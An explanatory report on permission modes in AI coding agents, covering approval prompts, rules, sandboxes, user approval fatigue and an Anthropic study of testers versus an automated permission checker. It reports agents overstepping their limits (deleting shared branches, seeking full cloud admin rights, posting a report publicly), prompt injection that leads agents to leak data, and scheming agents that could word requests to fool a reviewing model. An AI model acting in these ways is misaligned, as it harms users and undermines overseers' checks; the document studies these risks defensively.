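# Do permission modes in AI agents reduce harm?

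## What permission modes are and what harm they are meant to prevent

A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions an AI agent may take in a session without asking the user first. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use "AI agent" for a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software so that it can call and run external tools. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read and change a software project's files and run commands in a terminal. Other agents operate a web browser or a whole desktop. Permission modes range from only reading to acting without any checks, and a user or an administrator must choose one.

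### Where an action can be stopped

A language model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how a model can act by using tools. The model evaluates the user's prompt, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code, when asked to fix failing tests, might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

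Each of those steps is a tool call, a request from the model to run a particular tool with particular inputs. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request, but it can also hold it back, ask someone to decide, or refuse it. Permission modes apply after the model makes a request and before the harness runs it, while instructions to the model apply earlier. A user who writes "be careful with the database" may change what the model attempts, but Anthropic notes that such instructions do not change what Claude Code allows.

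When a request needs the user's approval, the harness pauses it and shows a permission prompt. In Claude Code, the prompt for a terminal command shows the command and a short description of it. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that kind, or reject it, and can often switch to a mode in which the agent acts more independently.

### The ladder of modes

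One request can illustrate all the modes. Programmers who use the version-control system Git keep parallel lines of work in "branches", which can exist on their own machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

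The table shows how the main modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the Claude Code documentation as of early December 2026, handle that deletion command.

| Mode | What runs without a permission prompt | What happens to the deletion command |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only ("plan") | Reading, plus exploratory commands that a second model approves, where auto mode is available | The agent should only propose it; if it tries the command anyway, the second model or the user decides |
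| Manual | Reading inside the project folder and a few other low-risk actions | It waits for the user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the project folder | It waits for the user |
| Auto | Whatever the second model does not block | The second model should block it |
| Bypass | Almost everything | It runs at once |

Read-only mode protects the branches while the user stays in it. Once the agent presents its plan, the user can approve it and either continue in auto mode or keep reviewing each edit, and the new mode then governs the deletion. However, according to the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's blocks in a session where bypass mode is available, an exception that a user could easily miss. The model is still instructed not to edit anything, but any edit or command it attempts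 will run.

In manual mode, the agent can list the branches without asking for permission, because Claude Code recognizes the read-only forms of Git commands. The deletion triggers a permission prompt, which can prevent harm only if the user notices that the command targets the server.

Accepting edits automatically makes no difference for this request. The mode waives prompts for editing files and for creating, moving, copying or removing them inside the project folder, but the user still sees the same prompt as in manual mode before the agent deletes a Git branch. If the request had been to clean up old files, the two modes would have differed, because the agent could have removed files in the project without asking.

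In auto mode, now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a second model called the permission checker approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic says the checker should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The checker is not guaranteed to block such a command.

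In bypass mode, the command runs without a prompt. Claude Code still follows explicit rules that deny an action or require it to ask first, and by default it still asks before running commands that it recognizes as deleting critical system folders. None of the built-in safeguards covers branches on a server. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. A sixth mode, for automated scripts, refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user.

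Codex offers a similar range of modes by combining two settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it needs approval. In the standard preset, Codex can read, edit and run commands inside the project folder, but it has no network access and cannot write to the subfolder where Git keeps its records. Deleting a local branch requires writing to that subfolder, and deleting a remote one requires the network, so "clean up old branches" should trigger an approval request in either case. If the user has turned approval requests off but left the sandbox on, the deletion fails. If the user has turned on Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, a second model approves or rejects the request, and the sandbox limits stay the same. Full access removes both the sandbox and the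 approval requests.

### Approval, rules and sandboxes

Products often present three different controls in one menu. With *approval*, the user or a permission checker decides on a particular action when the agent proposes it. With a *rule*, the user or an administrator decides in advance about a class of actions, and the harness applies that decision to each action that matches. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks them. A *sandbox* is a technical boundary on the files, programs and network addresses that the agent can reach, and it restricts actions run inside it whether or not anyone approved them.

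In Anthropic's kit for developers, the harness compares a tool call with the deny rules, then applies the permission mode, then looks for an allow rule. It asks for a decision only if none of these has approved or blocked the call. Because deny rules come first, a rule against deleting branches still applies in bypass mode. Allow rules have no effect in that mode, because the call is approved before the harness looks for them.

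A boundary the user states in conversation is weaker than a rule. If the user types "don't push", the checker in auto mode treats the remark as a reason to block matching actions. But it rereads the remark from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the remark can drop out when Claude Code condenses a long session. A deny rule does not get lost this way, but it matches the text of a command, so it may miss the same program invoked in another form. Anthropic therefore says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

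A sandbox restricts commands regardless of how they are worded. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how the operating system limits what terminal commands, and every program they start, can read, write and contact. The sandbox built into Claude Code covers terminal commands but not the agent's own file-editing tools, and when the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, with a prompt for each application. A sandbox also cannot distinguish actions the user wants from those the user does not want. An agent with access to the team's server and credentials for it can delete the wrong remote branches as easily as the right ones, while an agent without network access cannot delete any. Anthropic notes more generally that any environment with an outward network connection can leak whatever data the agent can read.

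Approval prompts and sandboxes also affect each other in practice. In Codex, approval lets a command run outside the sandbox, so a careless "yes" can undo a technical limit. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets commands inside its sandbox run without a prompt, on the reasoning that the sandbox makes approval unnecessary.

### Four sources of dangerous actions

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

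The first is overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior. The agent understands the goal and tries to reach it, but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case from inside the company. A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

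Honest mistakes happen when an agent is wrong about what an action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. In one entry in the incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

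In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. Anthropic's example is a file containing an instruction to send the project's stored secrets to an outside address "for validation".

The last source of harm is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for misalignment before release.

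The software developer Simon Willison uses only two categories, accidental damage and prompt injection, and worries more about prompt injection. Overreach is hard to distinguish from a mistake. Anthropic describes the deleted branches in the same passage as both the result of a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness.

Blocking the action is the defense in all four cases, as Anthropic argues, but some are harder to catch than others. Overreach looks like sensible problem-solving. In an honest mistake, the command may not show the fact that matters, such as who owns the job, so the approver can make the same error as the agent. Approval protects least against a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, caution that OpenAI's reviewing model does not protect against such scheming, because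 the agent could word its request to look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

### What "reduces harm" has to mean

A permission mode reduces harm if it leads to less harm than a named alternative would for the same work.

The miss rate of Anthropic's checker is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic concedes that whether this rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably a step back for someone who would have reviewed every action carefully. In its August 2026 article on the change of default, Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode can therefore reduce harm compared with bypass mode or an average user's review, but increase it compared with careful review.

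The condition about equal work matters because a mode can reduce harm just by reducing how much the agent does. An agent in read-only mode can't delete any branches, including those the user wants cleaned up. A mode can also lower the harm per task but raise the total, if people hand more work to the agent because it interrupts them less. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

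Within a single comparison, a mode prevents a harm only if three links hold: the dangerous action reaches an approval step, the approver recognizes it, and the refusal actually stops the harm. The share of dangerous actions that end without harm because of the approval step is then a product:

share stopped = coverage × (1 − miss rate) × share of refusals that hold

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach an approval step. The miss rate here counts only those actions. In a hypothetical case where 80% of dangerous actions reach approval, the approver refuses 90% of those, and 90% of the refusals prevent the action, the mode stops about 65% of dangerous actions. Even a perfect approver would raise that only to 72%.

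Failures of coverage are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review, and 720 went to the reviewing model. Most of the unreviewed actions were presumably harmless and the sandbox limited the rest, so these figures do not put coverage at 7%. But a destructive edit inside the project folder would have run without review. Claude Code's auto mode also lets edits to most project files skip the checker, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Some products offer the user no approval step. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls.

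The miss rate means little without the false-block rate, the share of legitimate actions that the approver blocks. An approver that refused everything would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless because it would also block every legitimate action.

The third link is weaker than it looks, because an agent usually carries on after a refusal. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer denied seven actions. The agent then took a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The next route is not always safer. In one incident inside Anthropic, which began with a technical failure rather than a refusal, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore interrupt an agent after repeated denials. Claude Code does so after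 three in a row or twenty in a session. In manual mode, a plain "no" normally ends the agent's turn, while a "no" with a comment lets it continue with the comment as guidance.

A refusal can also come after earlier steps have done the damage. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the old version, but Anthropic points out that this does not work for actions on remote systems, which would include changes to a branch on the team's server.

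## Choosing a mode: what users do and why

A permission mode can prevent harm only in sessions that use it, so its value depends partly on who chooses it. Company logs are reliable evidence of what users do, but they don't show why. Surveys and interviews provide reasons, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### What the logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed usage figures. At the time, Claude Code still started in manual mode. Anthropic sorted interactive sessions from people who had signed up after September 19, 2025 by how many sessions each person had already run. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent runs without any manual approval, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

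Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, plays down the increase in a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but the increase was only four percentage points, so either description is defensible.

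Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from differences between the users who reach high session counts and those who don't. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published had averaged about five sessions a day, and such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. The published curve does not isolate change within individuals. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to show it.

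Anthropic published a second set of figures in August 2026, just before it changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

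These percentages count different things. The first is a share of sessions, so someone who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times as much as someone who opens one. The 62% is a share of users, but it includes anyone who once waived the prompt for a single harmless command. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of the people who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and in the second, about half did.

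UpGuard (2026), a security company, got lower numbers than Anthropic from 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python command, 22.2% allowed any use of the standard command for deleting files, and 19.7% allowed the agent to push changes to a shared repository. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule. Developers usually keep these files private, so the sample may lean towards careless or inexperienced users. Each file also covers one project, whereas Anthropic counted people. The files still show that people use rules to remove prompts and hardly ever to forbid anything. Claude Code encourages this by offering to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions. UpGuard notes that the suggested rule can cover a command with any arguments.

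Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". They also reported in April 2026 that most of the company's Codex Desktop use, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), ran in Auto-review mode. This does not mean that most employees had chosen the mode, because long unattended sessions consume many tokens.

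Telemetry from other companies provides only limited evidence that users supervise long tasks lightly. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code use at Jellyfish's corporate customers, found that a human was active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But Jellyfish defines a turn as a stretch of agent activity that ends when the human does something, so a very long turn is almost bound to include little human activity.

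### What users say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. They recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages describe this group and not developers in general.

Almost all of the 107 (98.1%) were comfortable granting read-only access. Most were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when the request had a clearly bounded scope (81.3%). Most were less willing when the agent wanted to delete files (69.2%) or when the request did not fit the task (67.3%). Many would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator rights over the machine (56.1%). Only 23.4%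 ruled out deletion entirely.

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, a figure that Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. The answers also depended heavily on how a question was worded. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

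In a second survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how they reviewed the code an agent wrote and how they approved the actions it took along the way. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for instance by deleting data or exposing a password.

Overall, 64% of users often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference well within chance. Only some specific review habits were linked to closer review of actions. People who inspected line-by-line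 changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without a close look, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

Wu and colleagues warn against treating every such approval as a mistake, since quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible. They did not ask about allow rules, so they could not tell how many actions had produced a prompt.

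How much autonomy people give an agent seems to depend more on the person than on the work. When respondents rated the autonomy they gave an agent for eleven activities, from documentation to security, differences between developers' average ratings accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities' average ratings for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes individual patterns and measurement error. People gave agents somewhat more autonomy in testing than in planning, but someone who gives an agent little autonomy in one activity tends to do the same in others. Wu and colleagues suggest this is partly because many products set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it awkward to vary them by task.

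### What drives the choice

Familiarity is the reason people give most readily for relaxing their oversight. One of Salerno's interviewees worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were always similar and "stopped caring". Among survey respondents, 31.8% said they watched the agent less once it had performed reliably. Both reasons come with experience, but only the second is based on how well the agent had worked.

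Time pressure can override everything else. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. In Wu's survey, half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to say this. The correlation is weak and concerns code, so it is only limited evidence about how users approve actions.

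People are also more relaxed when they think they can undo the damage. One of Salerno's interviewees relied on backups and Git to recover from an agent's mistakes, but still preferred to do deletions by hand. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, 19% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limiting or reversing damage. But users may wrongly assume that version control can undo everything an agent does, so Salerno and colleagues propose that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back.

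A sandbox has a similar effect. Three interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent ran in one, which is a reasonable trade for actions that stay inside it. It is less clear whether people who give agents more freedom generally set up such boundaries. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in each activity with the use of each of several safeguards and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs. More autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. With only 203 respondents, the survey could have missed weak relationships, but it offers no sign that people make up for looser approval with tighter limits.

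Respondents who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it does not arise only because frequent users hear about more incidents and also approve more. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than the others, for six of the seven types of action.

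### What users get if they choose nothing

Many users never open the settings, so the vendor chooses their mode. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. People who had already set another default kept it, though some saw a one-time question about switching. Enterprise customers and users of Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in at that point, which gave administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those three plans.

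By early December, according to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode on every plan and provider. But organizations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode. Automated runs started by a script also start in manual mode, and in these runs Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or program to grant it. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. A project's settings file cannot turn it on, so a downloaded project cannot enable it for the user.

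Other vendors have been more cautious about the starting point, as the table shows.

| Product | Default for new interactive sessions | Who decides when an action needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | The permission checker |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions, with common read-only commands allowed | The user |
| Codex | Sandbox limited to the project folder, network off | The user, when an action would leave the sandbox |

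The Copilot entry comes from Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Copilot's counterpart to auto mode, called Assisted permissions, is optional, and users must confirm a warning the first time they select it. Copilot defaults to manual permissions, with the large exception that sessions in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project, always allow everything. Techzine's *VS Code 1.124* reported that Microsoft had enabled Autopilot, which approves all tools automatically, "by default for all users". Since new sessions still start with manual permissions, this appears to mean that everyone can now select Autopilot, not that everyone starts in it.

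Codex takes reversibility into account when it recommends a mode. According to OpenAI, it checks on launch whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and ask for approval before acting outside the sandbox. Otherwise, it recommends read-only mode.

The way an interface offers a choice of mode probably matters, as does the mode a session starts in. In manual mode, Claude Code's prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode without further confirmation. This option appears when the user is most likely to be tired of prompts. Switching back to manual mode can also reduce oversight of some commands. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so that the permission checker reviews those commands. When the user returns to manual mode, the rules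 apply again, and the commands run with neither a prompt nor a checker.

The new default also changes how to read usage figures. Before August, a Claude Code user had to act to leave manual approval, so a session in bypass mode reflected somebody's decision, whereas a session in auto mode today may not reflect one. Anthropic's February and June figures predate the change, and how much the old default shaped them is unknown. The company acknowledged in February that everyone started in manual approval, so some of the drift away from it may have been users switching to settings they had wanted from the start.

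### Earned trust or fatigue

Anthropic has explained its users' behavior in two ways. In February it described the gradual move to auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". In August, when it argued for auto mode, it said that manual review could become habitual and noted that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The two explanations can both be true, because the first concerns people who turned prompts off and the second concerns people who still receive them. If users have learned from experience when an agent needs watching, having fewer prompts reduces safety only slightly. If they have stopped reading the prompts, each approval provides less protection than it seems to, and turning prompts off is a way to escape a nuisance. This second pattern is approval fatigue, a decline in attention to prompts as they accumulate.

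The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that users trust the agent and have not simply stopped paying attention, but interruptions could rise even if total attention fell. A user in manual mode can redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, while a user who has turned prompts off can only interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

Users who watch an agent mostly step in to get the work right, but they also catch some overreach. When Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections, and the next (17%) came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five common reasons Anthropic listed. Among Wu's respondents, the most common reason for intervening was a misunderstood task (65%), but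 51% had intervened because the agent changed more than they asked for, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users who reject that many plans are still paying some attention. The gap does not prove that they read plans closely and skip prompts, because users can also disagree with a plan's design, while most single commands are harmless.

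The most direct evidence for fatigue comes from a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned with paid testers. The testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Trust built up over months of use cannot explain a decline within one session. However, a long run of harmless prompts might have led the testers to expect the next one to be harmless too, which is a kind of trust, even if the agent had done little to earn it.

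Present evidence suggests that fatigue explains users' falling attention to individual prompts better than trust does. It is less clear why users move to full auto-approval, because they have good reasons to delegate more to a tool that works. Salerno and colleagues conclude that products that learn from past decisions should not assume that someone who has clicked "allow" many times wants the same answer given automatically in future, since that person may have been tired or rushed.

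Better data could separate fatigue from trust. Fatigue should build up with the number of prompts in a session and lift after a break, while trust should carry over to the next day and drop after the agent makes a serious mistake. Users who trust the agent should also relax only about the kinds of action that have gone well. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people across sessions and record each prompt, the time spent on it and the outcome. They would also need to know why a user stepped in, which Jellyfish Research could not tell because its data does not distinguish an interruption from a user adding context. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and that people who watch the agent and interrupt it review requests less closely because they supervise in another way. Testing the second hypothesis would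 also require planting harmful actions in unattended sessions to see whether the watchers step in before or after the damage.

Anthropic's change of default offers another way to test why users choose bypass mode. On several plans, Claude Code asks users who had set a different default, including some who had chosen bypass mode, whether they want to switch to auto mode. If the bypass users mainly wanted to avoid constant prompts, many should accept, since auto mode removes most prompts and keeps a check. They would have less reason to switch if they trusted the agent to work without any check.

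## Approving actions one at a time

In manual mode, the user does the job that auto mode gives to the permission checker. Manual mode prevents harm only when the user recognizes a dangerous action from its permission prompt and refuses it. People often fail at similar tasks on phones and in browsers, and most testers failed at this one when Anthropic measured it. The older research on phones and browsers also shows that a warning's design changes how people respond to it, so manual approval could work better than it often does now.

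### What the reviewer has to work out

At a permission prompt, the reviewer has to predict what the action will do, decide whether it fits the task, and judge how much damage it could cause. To stop the deletion of the old Git branches, the user would have had to notice that the command targeted the server, realize that this went beyond the cleanup they wanted, and know that colleagues might still need the branches.

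Many users take shortcuts when reviewing permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they skimmed requests, 31.8% checked which file a request named, and 25.2% focused on the command or the title. One interviewee who did pay attention found it exhausting, and had once approved an action only to see the agent do something unexpected.

Reading each prompt carefully may not help, because a command often does not show its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 31 of them, an uninformative prompt contributed to the misuse. One example is a request to run a project's setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything the script does, none of which appears in the prompt. Building a program carries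 a similar risk, because the build can run code from outside packages that the project depends on.

Long commands can be equally hard to judge. In another of their examples, the user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a small shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about the editing program that the script used. A user who chose it would have approved one trivial change and also let Codex make later edits with that program without asking.

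These reports show how approval can fail, but not how often. People are more likely to report a disaster than an uneventful session, and nobody knows how many prompts the same users answered correctly. For the same reason, the 80 reports in which users had let actions run without prompts do not show that running without prompts is more dangerous than reviewing uninformative ones.

Sometimes a reviewer needs to know what the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary and the agent is allowed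 to send files, so a reviewer who sees only this request can't tell that sending the report would break the user's restriction.

Approval prompts differ in how much information they give the reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026, 15 of which asked for approval while the agent was working. Some prompts asked only whether to allow an action, and many showed the raw command. Others added an explanation of the risk, a line-by-line preview of changes to a file, a plan, or a summary that the user could expand. The previews and plans were the most informative, but they appeared only when the user was approving file edits or a whole plan. Requests to run a command were far more common and usually showed a single line of text. Claude Code adds a short description, which helps only if it covers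 the effect that matters.

### Lessons from phones and browsers

Security researchers studied this problem for years before coding agents existed. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested the permission lists that Android phones then showed before installing an app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In September 2011, the researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements. A month later, they interviewed 25 others in a laboratory and watched them find and install an app on their own phones.

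Among both the survey respondents and the laboratory participants, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

Felt and colleagues based their study on a model in which a warning works only if the user, in turn, notices it, understands it, believes it, cares about the risk and acts. Users are more likely to notice a permission prompt in a coding agent because the agent stops until they answer, but they can answer without understanding the command.

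A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when Android permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect other users by warning them in app reviews. Permission prompts in a coding agent lack this backup, because usually only one person sees the request and the action runs as soon as that person approves it.

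Hossain and colleagues cite *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment on consent dialogs that Böhme and Köpsell published in 2010, as evidence that people accept a dialog by rule of thumb when it resembles boilerplate they have seen before. An agent's permission prompts look much the same whether the command lists files or deletes them, so their appearance gives the user little reason to slow down.

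Browser warnings have a better record. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in May and June 2013 to users who had agreed to share their data. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing sites. They clicked through more of the SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a website's identity, with rates of 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

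Akhawe and Felt concluded that the design of a warning can greatly affect what people do. Firefox required three clicks to get past its SSL warning and remembered the exception by default. Chrome required one click but repeated the warning on every visit. However, the comparison was observational. The two browsers had different users, and repeat visits to a site with a harmless fault kept adding click-throughs to Chrome's total but usually not to Firefox's.

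Later evidence that design matters is stronger. Google ran a field experiment on a new SSL warning for Chrome that used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. The share of users who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the new design to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

The accuracy of warnings probably matters as well as their design. Akhawe and Felt note that almost all malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas an SSL warning could result from a badly configured but harmless server. Permission prompts resemble SSL warnings in this respect, because most concern harmless actions. A user who approves the first hundred without reading them will usually suffer no consequences, and so learns not to read them.

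This loss of attention through repetition is called habituation, and approval fatigue is its counterpart among users of coding agents. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings that appeared more often. They also found signs that technically skilled users ignored more warnings than others did. They inferred skill partly from the use of pre-release browsers and did not check that assumption, but the result is a reason not to assume that developers will be more careful than the average phone user.

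Accounts of warning fatigue sometimes overstate it. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them, but they cite a study about security analysts and the alarms they handle at work. In Akhawe and Felt's field data, the clickthrough rate for SSL warnings was well below 90% in both browsers.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest test of permission prompts in a coding agent is Anthropic's, published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt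 never ran anything dangerous.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The permission checker used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that the checker allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
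|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that a person would have added little to the checker. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the checker alone, or about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the checker to a person would have raised the share stopped from 13.6% to 89.6%.

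Testers were also less likely to catch the commands that the checker missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they should have caught about 16 of the commands it missed, but they caught six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize, which weakens the case for using a person to back up the checker.

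The study's evidence of approval fatigue is that testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at a random point in the session. If testers who clicked faster tended to see more prompts before it appeared, some of the decline may be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

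Even taken at face value, the fatigue effect explains only part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Most of the problem must therefore have causes that were present near the start, perhaps including low stakes, a poor understanding of commands, or an expectation that the agent's requests would be harmless.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary use. Anthropic paid for the study and used it to support a change to its own product. Its article does not list the commands. It also gives no false-block rate for the testers or the checker on this test, so the scores do not show how much legitimate work either would have stopped. The text calls the participants professional testers, but the caption of the chart that Willison reproduced calls them developers, and it is unclear how much experience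 they had with coding agents.

Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, and said that confirmation fatigue was real. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's prompt injection claims, which came from separate tests.

The test environment probably made people seem less careful than they are. Testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and they could reasonably assume that they could not cause real damage in a paid study. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment in which 57 people met an SSL warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% clicked through, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords and did not play a role did so. In a later laboratory study of SSL warnings, over 40% of participants said the setting had encouraged them to continue.

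Such effects are large, but they would have to be much larger to reverse Anthropic's result. Even if people were three times as good at catching dangerous commands in their own projects, they would catch about 41%, less than half the share the checker caught.

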